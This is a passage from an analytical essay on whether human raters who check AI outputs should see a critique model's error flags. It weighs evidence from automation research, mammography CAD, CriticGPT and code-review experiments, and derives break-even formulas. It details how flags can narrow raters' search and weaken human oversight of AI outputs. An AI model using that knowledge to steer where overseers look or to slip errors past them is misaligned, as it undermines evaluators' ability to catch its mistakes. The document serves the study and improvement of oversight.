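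Reliance and compliance aren't fully separate. In a later experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced both, perhaps because people judged the whole system to be poor. A few false flags might therefore lead raters to check unflagged text more carefully. This isn't a reason to add false flags, since each one takes time to clear and can lead a rater to mark a correct passage as wrong.

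Reliance turns into complacency when people monitor an automated system less than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. They missed many of the faults the system failed to handle, but caught most of them when watching for engine faults was their only task.

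A rater with flags to resolve is in a similar position to the person flying the simulator. Resolving the flags competes with searching the rest of the document. The interface has no button for that search, and the form looks complete even if the rater skips it.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone who divides attention sensibly between many gauges will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that people look less often. By the same standard, missing some unflagged errors doesn't prove that a rater over-trusts the flags, particularly if the rater would have missed the same errors without them.

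An experiment with spelling and grammar checkers comes closer to that standard, because it compared the same unmarked errors with and without the software. Sixty-five students at an American university edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, some with the checker on and some with it off. The letter contained five errors that the software flagged, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out"), and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The researchers divided the students into higher and lower verbal ability groups using their university admissions test scores.

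When the software flagged real errors, both weaker and stronger students left fewer errors in the letter, and the weaker students caught up. False flags harmed both groups about equally, because students followed the bad advice and made correct text worse.

The checker had a different effect on the errors it missed. With it off, students with higher verbal ability were much better at finding these errors than weaker students. With it on, the stronger students left about twice as many in the letter as with it off, and did no better than the weaker group. This is displacement in ordinary prose. It affected the stronger students more because a rater who would miss "role-out" anyway can't get worse at spotting it when other words are underlined.

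The study was small, with five errors of each kind and fewer than 20 people in most of the groups, so the doubling is a rough figure. Spelling also differs from fact-checking, since a good speller recognizes many mistakes at a glance, but few people would recognize a wrong splashdown site for Apollo 11 that way. Still, the result suggests that hiring better raters may not solve the problem. It also seems at odds with Mason and colleagues' finding that only the more reflective students gained from supplied highlights. Skilled people may gain more from good marks and also lose more when the marks are incomplete.

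The experiment doesn't show why the stronger students missed more errors. They may have believed that the checker had covered the whole letter, or they may just have been glad to leave the tedious part to it, and either would leave the same errors uncorrected. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could tell one group exactly how many errors the software misses and see whether those students start finding them. If they don't, the belief wasn't the main problem.

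### Ending the search early

Radiologists have known for decades that finding one abnormality on an X-ray makes them more likely to miss a second. They call this "satisfaction of search", although feeling satisfied is only one possible cause. The first finding may also take up attention, or lead the radiologist to look for more of the same kind. A flag gives the rater a finding immediately, so the rater might stop searching sooner.

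The best evidence on marks and missed targets comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), in which a program marks suspicious spots on a medical image. American regulators approved the first system for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to read the image without the marks first, then look again with them displayed. Used this way, the marks could only add to what the radiologists had already found.

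Alberdi and colleagues (2004) examined what happens when such a program fails. Twenty people trained to read mammograms judged 60 cases with CAD output, and 19 others judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately included many cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. Readers with CAD identified fewer of the cancers overall. The difference was largest for cancer cases where the program had placed no mark. Readers with CAD recalled about 21% of these for further tests, compared with about 46% for readers without it.

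That is an increase in misses from 54% to 79%. The figure probably overstates the harm in a clinic, because the program failed far more often in this set than it normally would, and readers who were used to a better program had little chance to adjust. The two groups were also different people, so some of the gap may reflect skill. Still, a rating interface can create the same conditions when a critique model works well on most answers but poorly on a particular topic.

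Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) studied the problem in the laboratory, where they could control the marks. In two experiments, 47 untrained people searched for targets hidden in visual noise while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors (items that resemble targets). In the first experiment, in which the marks showed possible target locations, people did better overall with CAD but missed unmarked targets significantly more often than they missed comparable targets without CAD.

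The result was more encouraging in the second experiment, where the marks were meant to help people decide whether an item was a target, rather than where to find one. The marks brought no measurable benefit, but they caused no significant loss on unmarked targets. In both experiments, though, people using CAD looked at a smaller part of the image. Eye movements alone would have suggested a loss in the second experiment that the answers didn't show, so searching less widely doesn't always mean finding less.

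Kunar and colleagues (2017) had people with no medical training search for cancers in real mammograms. Cancers were rare, as they are in screening, and people already miss more targets when targets are rare. Computer-aided detection (CAD) helped when it marked a cancer correctly, but when it left a cancer unmarked, participants were more likely to miss it than without the aid. Kunar found signs of over-reliance again in later, similar experiments.

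Older CAD programs also had disappointing results in everyday practice. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared more than 600,000 screening mammograms read with or without CAD across the United States. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists who worked both ways detected a significantly smaller share of cancers with CAD. Clinics hadn't assigned the program at random, so other differences between the cases may account for part of the gap.

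Modern AI systems are much more accurate, and trials of them look better. Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored the scans for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to results published in 2025.

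A higher detection rate could still hide displacement, because gains on marked cancers might outweigh losses on unmarked ones. A better test is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include many that radiologists missed. In the trial's 2026 results, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. If marks had caused radiologists to overlook many unmarked cancers, the rate should have been higher with AI. But the trial tested marks together with a new way of allocating readers, so it can't isolate the effect of the marks.

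Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas that contained cancer and looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their accuracy improved. The narrower search did no net harm here because the system usually pointed to the right place.

Whether raters can safely check unflagged text less depends heavily on the system being right. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms and told them the suggestions came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46% when it wasn't. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists relied too much on wrong ratings rather than neglecting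 unmarked areas, but the study shows that a system's good reputation can lead people to accept its mistakes.

### How text differs from images

Mammogram results don't apply directly to text, because a radiologist can view an image in any order and may never look directly at most of it, while a rater normally reads from the first line to the last. Flags therefore probably affect rereading more than first reading, as highlights did for Yeari and colleagues. Only a rater who jumps from flag to flag reads in a way that resembles searching an image.

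Looking in the right place is also a smaller part of finding an error in text than of finding a tumour in a scan. A radiologist who looks at a tumour has a fair chance of recognizing it, even if it is faint, but a rater who reads the splashdown sentence sees no sign that it is wrong. The rater has to know the answer or look it up, so the effort that flags might displace is mostly thinking and searching other sources.

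Errors are much more common in AI-generated answers than cancers are in screening, where more than 99% of women have none. A rater who finds one factual error has good reason to expect more, especially in a long answer. A rater who stops there is therefore more likely to miss something than a radiologist who stops after finding one tumour, which is usually the only one. Raters may also be more willing to keep looking because they find errors often enough to stay alert.

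Flags could improve the checking of unflagged text on the same subject, because sentences depend on one another more than spots on an X-ray do. For example, a rater who opens an article about Apollo 11 to check a flagged launch date may come across the Pacific splashdown. Researchers have also looked for displacement in code review, which resembles rating more closely than mammography does.

### What uncertainty flags miss

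In the calculations above, all errors were equally likely to be flagged. In practice, every program tends to miss certain kinds of error. Flags based on a model's uncertainty appear only where the model's repeated answers disagree. If the model has learned a falsehood, it may give the same wrong answer each time, and the claim will look certain.

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They split answers from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, into short claims. For each claim, they generated 20 more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it, leaving out answers that didn't mention it. Five people then checked 2,000 of the claims against outside sources. The error counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

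| Share of answers contradicting the claim | Claims | Wrong | Approximate number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 20% to under 40% | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 40% to under 60% | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 60% to under 80% | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Disagreement is a good sign of error. An interface that flagged every claim contradicted by at least half of the answers would flag 291 claims, 77.7% of them correctly. It would leave 1,709 claims unflagged, of which 8.6% are wrong. Its recall would be about 61%, close to the figure in the worked example. A rater who assumed 95% recall would expect only about 1.2% of the unflagged claims to be wrong.

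Flagging more claims would have limited benefit, because nearly a quarter of the errors (about 91 of roughly 373) were claims that more than four-fifths of the answers supported. The researchers designed SpanUQ to improve on this by estimating uncertainty from the model's internal activity, which may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in the text. Even so, among the 40% of claims it rated most certain, 6.3% were wrong.

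Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer may reasonably conclude that the rest has passed a check, when it has not been checked. They advise designers to avoid any visual style that suggests unhighlighted text has been verified. The danger is greatest with errors that the model repeats, because a rater who checks the claim by asking the same model again will probably get the same wrong answer.

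## Deciding whether raters should see a critique model's flags

Showing raters a critique model's flags improves error detection only if the extra errors they catch in flagged passages outnumber the additional ones they miss in unflagged text. Three experiments with people checking summaries or code offer evidence on this tradeoff. In two, both run at OpenAI, critiques helped people find problems they would otherwise have missed. In the third, professional developers who started from an AI review found no more of the seeded errors than developers who started without one. All three used models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and current critique models catch far more errors.

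### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to find flaws in summaries of passages roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Each summary covered one aspect of its passage, such as the setting of a story. Raters had to write as many different critiques as they could think of, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Half the time, they also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, sorted by the model's predictions of how helpful they were. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click.

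Raters with this help wrote about 50% more critiques and took only a little longer. They also gave lower scores. On summaries written by the model itself, aided raters found something to criticize in 78% and gave an average score of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unaided raters.

More complaints and lower scores could just mean that raters accepted whatever critiques the model produced. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. Aided raters found the flaw 45% of the time and unaided raters 27% of the time, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the aided critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. This is the strongest evidence for showing raters a model's critiques.

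The results are less informative about flaws that the model missed. For every ten critiques from unaided raters, aided raters submitted about fifteen, but roughly ten of those came from the model, so they wrote only about half as many of their own. The missing five may have been points that the model had already made, in which case nothing was lost, or flaws that raters stopped looking for. Saunders and colleagues also counted critiques that were both valid and novel, and found 0.24 per misleading summary with help and 0.18 without. This is only weak evidence that raters kept looking, because the difference is smaller than the sampling error and the count doesn't separate copied critiques from those that raters wrote themselves.

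The raters also saw a list of critiques rather than marks in the text, and most of the model's critiques were about something a summary had left out. In one example, a summary describes a medieval kingdom but doesn't mention that the story takes place in the video game Minecraft. An interface can't highlight a missing sentence, so if it turns critiques into flags without a separate way to show omissions, it will lose much of what helped these raters.

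### CriticGPT and its human partners

McAleese and colleagues tested something closer to a flag, since CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code. They used two sets of faulty programs. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and the researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The other set contained natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. The inserted bugs were more serious on average and harder for people to find, but the natural ones are more like the errors raters see at work.

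CriticGPT caught far more of the seeded bugs than contractors reviewing alone. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on seeded bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they didn't know some of the Python libraries and some of the bugs were hard.

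To test people and the model together, the researchers gave contractors a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The reviews they produced this way were substantially more comprehensive than those they wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than purely human ones.

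However, the teams' reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone. The contractors made the reviews more precise by removing bad comments, but if they had also found many bugs in the unflagged code, comprehensiveness should have risen, unless they deleted a similar number of correct comments. This isn't clear evidence of displacement, because CriticGPT was so much better at finding bugs that the contractors may have had little to add even when they searched hard. Comprehensiveness was also measured coarsely, as a seven-point rating of whether a review had omitted any clear and severe problem, so an occasional extra bug might not have changed the rating.

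The same researchers' check of "flawless" ChatGPT answers also supports showing critiques, even though most of those answers came from non-code tasks, on which CriticGPT had not been trained. Second raters downgraded 24% of the answers in which the critic raised a problem, compared with 6% in plain re-rating. The practical value depends on how often the critic raised a problem. If it did so for a quarter of all answers, those downgrades would be 6% of the total, so raters would find as many serious flaws as in plain re-rating while reviewing only a quarter as many answers.

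### A code review experiment with no gain

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). Its 29 participants, all but one of them working developers, had a median of ten years' programming experience and completed 72 reviews. The reviews covered six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a tic-tac-toe game, each with a Java and a Python version. The researchers seeded 48 issues across the twelve versions, including duplicated code, faulty logic, and documentation that didn't match the program. They avoided very obvious bugs, such as crashes.

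For a third of the reviews, developers started without a review. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, with comments attached to lines of code. For the rest, the researchers wrote a review that covered every seeded issue, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that a program had generated it. This review simulated the output of a critique model with perfect recall. Developers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own.

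| | No supplied review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Seeded issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Distinct lines with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
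| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who were given ChatGPT's reviews started with 42% of the seeded issues already marked, but they finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help.

They did report more issues overall, but the additional ones tended to be minor. Two other developers scored the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the seeded issues, 1.8 for other issues that unaided developers found, and 1.6 for other issues that ChatGPT raised. These scores are rough, since the two developers agreed only modestly. In one case, ChatGPT missed that a function converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16, and in another it suggested adding explanatory comments to code that was already fairly clear.

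The supplied reviews didn't save time either. Developers who received one took longer on average, even when every comment was correct, probably because they had to check each comment against the code, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Confidence didn't differ significantly either, so asking these developers how sure they were wouldn't have revealed that the reviews weren't helping them find more of the seeded issues.

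### How many issues they should have found

To judge whether the developers searched less, we need to know how many issues they would have found if the flags had not affected their search. That number depends on how much their own findings overlapped with ChatGPT's.

Suppose the two were independent, so that developers were just as likely to find an issue ChatGPT had missed as one it had caught. Out of 100 seeded issues, ChatGPT would mark 42 and leave 58. Developers would find half of those 58, or 29, for a total of 71:

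0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71

Now suppose ChatGPT marked only issues the developers would have found anyway. The total would stay at 50 even if the developers searched as hard as ever.

The truth is probably in between, because some issues are easier than others for both people and models. Suppose half of the issues are easy and half are hard, ChatGPT catches 70% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, and developers catch 80% and 20%. The averages are still 42% for ChatGPT and 50% for developers. With no displacement, the two together would catch 94% of the easy issues and about 31% of the hard ones, or 63% overall.

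| Assumption, with no displacement | Expected share found with ChatGPT's review |
|---|---|
| Independent findings | 71% |
| Some issues easier for both | 63% |
| Complete overlap | 50% |

If developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct comments, the observed 50% implies that they found only about 8 of the 58 issues it had missed, or 14%. Under independence, they would have found 50% of those issues without flags, and the shortfall would be displacement. With complete overlap, they would have found only 14% without flags, and there would be no displacement.

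This calculation mixes a mean (the 42%) with medians (both 50% figures), and medians don't add up the way means do. One of the twelve versions contained only one seeded issue, so a reviewer scored either 0% or 100% on it. Tufano and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the individual issues, adjusting for the program and the developer's experience. It estimated almost exactly the same odds of finding an issue with ChatGPT's review as without it, but the 95% margin of error ran from about half those odds to about double. Starting from a detection rate of 50%, that means a range of 33% to 66%, which includes 63% but falls just short of the independent benchmark of 71%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the results for issues in the same review come from one developer and so aren't independent.

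### Displacement or overlap

The lines that developers commented on help distinguish the two explanations. The aided reviews covered 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 covered by the unaided reviews. If developers had found everything they would have found alone and also kept ChatGPT's comments, the aided reviews should have covered at least as many lines as the unaided ones. Overlap between ChatGPT's comments and the developers' own can't explain the drop, because a line counts once whether one or both commented on it. On the Java version of one program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where only one of them had commented, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's help raised three such issues.

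This suggests some displacement, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The average number of lines covered per review hardly changed, so developers with the aid mainly commented on the same places as each other rather than on less code. A comment can also cover a whole function, so a few long ones could shift the total by dozens of lines. And a developer may read a line carefully without commenting on it.

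However, the complete review doesn't seem to have stopped developers from reporting other problems. Developers who received it kept 4.0 of its issues on average and reported 9.6 in total, so they added about 5.6 of their own. Unaided developers reported 7.7, of which roughly 2 were seeded, leaving about 5.7 others. Developers who received ChatGPT's review added about 4.7, but ChatGPT had already raised many minor problems that they might otherwise have reported themselves.

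Checking what share of the seeded issues that ChatGPT missed were found by unaided developers could settle much of this. If they found about half, most of the shortfall was displacement, and if they found only about 14%, it was overlap. The researchers have published their data, so somebody could work this out without another experiment. Until then, the most reasonable reading is that ChatGPT's comments drew developers away from some of the places they would otherwise have examined, and that part of the missing gain was never available.

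### When recall is high enough

The experiments disagree partly because the aids differed in strength relative to the people using them. On their own, raters in the summary experiment found the hidden flaw only 27% of the time, and CriticGPT easily outperformed the contractors. The developers were harder to help because they found half of the seeded issues on their own, while ChatGPT found only 42%.

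Let *r* be the recall of the flags, *u* the rater's unaided detection rate, and *d* the share of unflagged errors that the rater still finds when flags are on the screen. If the rater keeps every correct flag, the share of errors found is:

r + (1 − r)d

Flags help if raters find a larger share of errors with them than without them. If the critique model's recall, *r*, is higher than the unaided detection rate, *u*, flags help even if the rater ignores all the unflagged text. If *r* is lower, the rater has to find at least (*u* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) of the unflagged errors to break even. For the developers, that is 0.08/0.58, or 14%, which is about the share they found.

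The formula weights all errors equally, but a rating usually depends more on one wrong conversion function than on several missing comments. A designer should therefore compare recall and unaided detection for serious errors only. The formula also doesn't account for the harm false flags do.

### What changes with stronger critics

AI reviewers' recall has risen quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software that had each introduced a bug developers later confirmed and fixed. In February 2026, the best model named the bug in its five most important comments 47.7% of the time. By July, the best model, Claude Opus 5, did so 71.9% of the time. Recall on scientific papers is similar. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model found 71.6% of seeded errors, and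 in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best one found 71 out of 100.

On some narrow tasks, critique models already perform much better than professionals. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 written radiology reports containing errors. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors. The radiologists did so for between 45% and 67%, and took about ten times as long.

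Displacement does less harm when recall is higher, because fewer errors remain in the unflagged text. The table applies the formula to a rater who finds 50% of errors unaided.

| Recall of the flags | Rater finds no unflagged errors | Rater finds 14% of them | Rater finds 50% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 50% | 71% |
| 72% | 72% | 76% | 86% |
| 96% | 96% | 97% | 98% |

If flags cut the detection of unflagged errors from 50% to 14%, the rater loses 21 percentage points at the lowest recall, 10 at the middle one and about 1 at the highest. At 72% recall, a rater who checks only the flagged passages still finds far more errors than one working alone. The developers' disappointing result would therefore probably not recur with a critic this strong, provided it performed as well on their code as it did in testing.

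That condition often fails. On private code from a large company, the AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of its bugs could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project. The reviewers also did worse on large, varied changes and on bugs that required connecting distant parts of a program, and they were sometimes misled by the description of a change. A critic that clearly outperforms raters on public code may therefore be no better than they are on a company's private code.

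A recall figure also covers only the errors that the test counted. Wang and colleagues counted errors that a reader could find in the report's text, such as a fracture on the left in one paragraph and on the right in another. They excluded abnormalities that appeared in the scan but not in the report. A critic could therefore have 96% recall on this test and still not flag a report that overlooks a tumour.

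People can still catch some of what strong critics miss. In Yang and colleagues' set of open-source bugs, human reviewers had caught half before developers accepted the change, and the other half came to light only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first kind and 64.2% of the second. It would have found far fewer of the second kind if its findings had overlapped completely with people's, so the two sets of findings were much closer to being independent.

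The same figures give a rough idea of how many bugs displacement could cause a team to miss. In a set of 100 bugs with this even split, the model would miss about 28, and human reviewers would catch about 10 of those. If reviewers stopped searching beyond the flags, the team would miss those 10 as well. The researchers chose the even split, so the proportion in any particular project could be quite different.

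Human and AI reviewers of scientific papers also tend to notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compared their comments on 70 papers and found that AI systems listed more concrete technical problems, while people concentrated on broader judgements. If flags lead a human reviewer to spend their time on technical details, the review may lack the broader judgements that only the human would have made.

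### People working with stronger models

Higher recall doesn't guarantee that people will use the aid well. The best recent evidence is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with reasons, or worked through a question that Google's Gemini had divided into parts and mostly filled in. The researchers combined three raters' answers to each question.

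Raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters improved on the questions that the models got right, so the losses barely showed in the average. On detailed unsafe plans, where a mistake means approving something dangerous, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini.

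Shi and colleagues studied suggested answers, which probably invite more deference than flagged passages do. The losses are closer to over-reliance than to displacement. The comparison was also observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the gap. Still, the results show why a designer shouldn't judge an aid by overall accuracy alone. The raters got worse on the cases that the model gets wrong, which are the cases where people are most useful.

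Checking a model's claims doesn't necessarily protect people from its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research GPT-4's answers online and gave some of them guidance from the model on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment on human-AI teams and concluded that its success probably depended partly on people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

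Even experts may struggle to check a strong critic's claims thoroughly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals, and several were impressed that the AI had read the analysis code. One thought a criticism was right but couldn't be certain because they hadn't gone through all the code. Another checked a criticism by asking Claude Code, an AI programming tool. As critics raise more technical problems, raters may more often have to choose between trusting a flag and asking another model about it, which leaves even less time for the unflagged text.

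Raters who notice a mistake also don't always change their rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rated teaching videos saw AI scores that included planted errors. They agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct scores, but they rarely revised their own ratings. The summary raters, however, gave lower scores when they saw critiques. A designer therefore has to check both how many errors raters notice and whether flags change the final ratings.

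None of these studies randomly assigned raters to see or not see a strong critic's flags and then measured what they missed elsewhere. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a small planned trial that comes closer. Fifty students will review research and lock in their first judgement. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue alone for the same length of time. The trial should show whether feedback helps people find major problems, but it can't show whether flags disrupt a first reading, because nobody will see the feedback until they have finished it.

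For now, the decision should depend on whether the critic's recall is higher than the raters' unaided detection rate on the same kind of work. If recall is clearly higher for serious errors, the designer should usually show the flags, because hiding them would likely make raters miss more errors than displacement would. If recall is lower or unknown, it is safer to withhold the flags until raters have finished a first review, as Tufano and colleagues suggest.

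The designer should also compare raters who see the flags with the critique model alone. If the raters find no additional errors, as in the CriticGPT teams, the developer is paying them mainly to remove false flags. That may be worth the money, but the developer shouldn't treat the resulting ratings as a human check of the whole document.

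## Setting how much to flag

A designer can show raters a few flags that are very likely to be right, or many flags that are doubtful. Most error detectors give each passage a suspicion score, and the designer picks the score above which a passage is flagged. Lowering this cut-off raises recall but usually lowers precision.

A detector can rank passages well and still flag poorly if the cut-off is wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a program that judges whether source documents support each claim in an AI-generated answer. Given a random pair of claims, one supported and one not, the program scored the unsupported one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. At the chosen cut-off, however, it flagged 2,584 of 6,921 claims, and 1,549 of those flags were false. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims (recall), but only 40% of its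 flags were correct (precision), so a rater would have to check five flags on average to find two errors. The researchers found another cut-off that balanced precision and recall better.

### The break-even rule

The formula in the previous section assumed that raters keep every correct flag, but in practice they reject some. Let *h* be the share of flagged errors that the rater accepts as errors. As before, *r* is the recall of the flags, *d* is the share of unflagged errors that the rater still finds, and *u* is the unaided detection rate. Flags raise the total number of errors found if:

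r·h + (1 − r)·d > u

The first term covers errors found through flags, and the second covers errors found elsewhere. Solving for *d* gives the share of unflagged errors that the rater has to find for the flags to be worthwhile:

d > (u − r·h) / (1 − r)

ChatGPT's code reviews had 42% recall, and developers who worked without them found 50% of the errors. If raters accept 90% of correct flags, they catch 37.8% of all errors that way, and they need to find more than (0.50 − 0.378)/0.58, or about 21%, of the unflagged errors to do better than they would without flags. At 75% recall, raters catch 67.5% of all errors from the flags alone, so the flags help even if raters ignore the rest of the document. The table shows the minimum for other combinations, with unaided detection still at 50%.

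| Recall of the flags | Rater accepts all correct flags | Rater accepts 90% | Rater accepts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 14% | 21% | 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recall of 75% is realistic for current detectors. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini flagged at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as errors. A second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human marking. Leaving those out would raise recall to about 89%, if GPT-5.4 judged them correctly and the passages the detector flagged were all real errors. But any overlap counted as a hit. When the detector marked too little, its flag was on average 31 words shorter than the human one, so a rater who reads only the highlighted words could still miss the error.

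A designer can estimate precision by checking the flagged passages, but estimating recall means looking for errors in the unflagged text too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited AI answers about heart disease, but only for questions on which the program had flagged something. The researchers therefore added a separate expert check for errors among the claims the program had accepted.

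Designers also need to measure how often raters accept correct flags, because the rate can be lower than they expect. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer was found only after the screening. The program marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cases, a recall of 52%. Radiologists detected 32.2% of the cancers without the marks and 42.1% with them. If they had acted on every correct mark, they would have detected at least 52%, so they accepted at most about 82% of the correct marks.

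The magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported a similar problem in a Chicago study by Robert Nishikawa and his colleagues. A computer program's marks raised radiologists' detection of breast cancers only from 58% to 64%. Radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct mark when the cancer was visible in two views of the breast but the program marked it in only one. Cancers marked in only one view were often subtler, which may explain the difference. Still, a rater might doubt a flag on a wrong date if the same date appears unflagged in the next paragraph.

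Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, had one radiologist ignore every marked area and report only abnormalities elsewhere. The radiologist found 76% of abnormalities without marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones when marks were present, depending on the program's settings, which included recall of 50% and 90%. At 50% recall, a reader who accepted 90% of correct marks would need to find 62% of the unmarked abnormalities to match that 76%, slightly more than this radiologist ever did. At 90% recall, the accepted marks alone would account for 81% of abnormalities, more than the radiologist found without marks. These results come from one person following an unusual instruction, and the abnormalities that the program missed may have been harder to see.

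### When the gravest errors go unflagged

The rule counts a misspelled name and a dangerous drug dose as one error each. If the critique model is better at finding trivial errors than serious ones, flags can raise the number of errors found while making the ratings worse.

Suppose a set of answers contains 80 minor errors and 20 serious ones, and each serious error matters ten times as much as a minor one. A critique model flags 80% of the minor errors but only 10% of the serious ones. Without flags, the rater finds half of each kind. With flags, the rater accepts 90% of the correct flags and finds 20% of the unflagged errors.

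| | Present | Flagged | Found without flags | Found with flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 80 | 64 | 40 | 60.8 |
| Grave errors | 20 | 2 | 10 | 5.4 |
| All errors, counted equally | 100 | 66 | 50 | 66.2 |
| All errors, weighted by gravity | 280 | 84 | 140 | 114.8 |

With flags, the rater finds 66% of errors instead of 50%. But when errors are weighted by severity, detection falls from 50% to 41%, because the rater misses almost half of the severe errors they would have caught without flags.

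The break-even rule still works with weighted recall, here 84/280, or 30%. The rater would then have to find at least 33% of the unflagged errors, weighted in the same way, rather than 20%. The designer has to use judgement to choose the weights, but that is usually better than weighting every error equally, which is also a choice. The problem is realistic, since the additional issues that ChatGPT raised in the code review experiment tended to be less serious than the seeded ones.

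A designer can use different cut-offs for different kinds of error. In a medical answer, even a doubtful flag on a dose may be worth showing, while a flag on wording should appear only if it is very likely to be right.

### What false flags cost

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding whether a flag is worth showing. They built an AI code reviewer at OpenAI, partly drawing on the earlier work on CriticGPT. Writing *P* for the probability that the flag is correct, *S* for the cost that catching the error saves, *V* for the cost of checking the flag, and *F* for the damage done by a false alarm, the expected benefit is:

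P·S − V − (1 − P)·F

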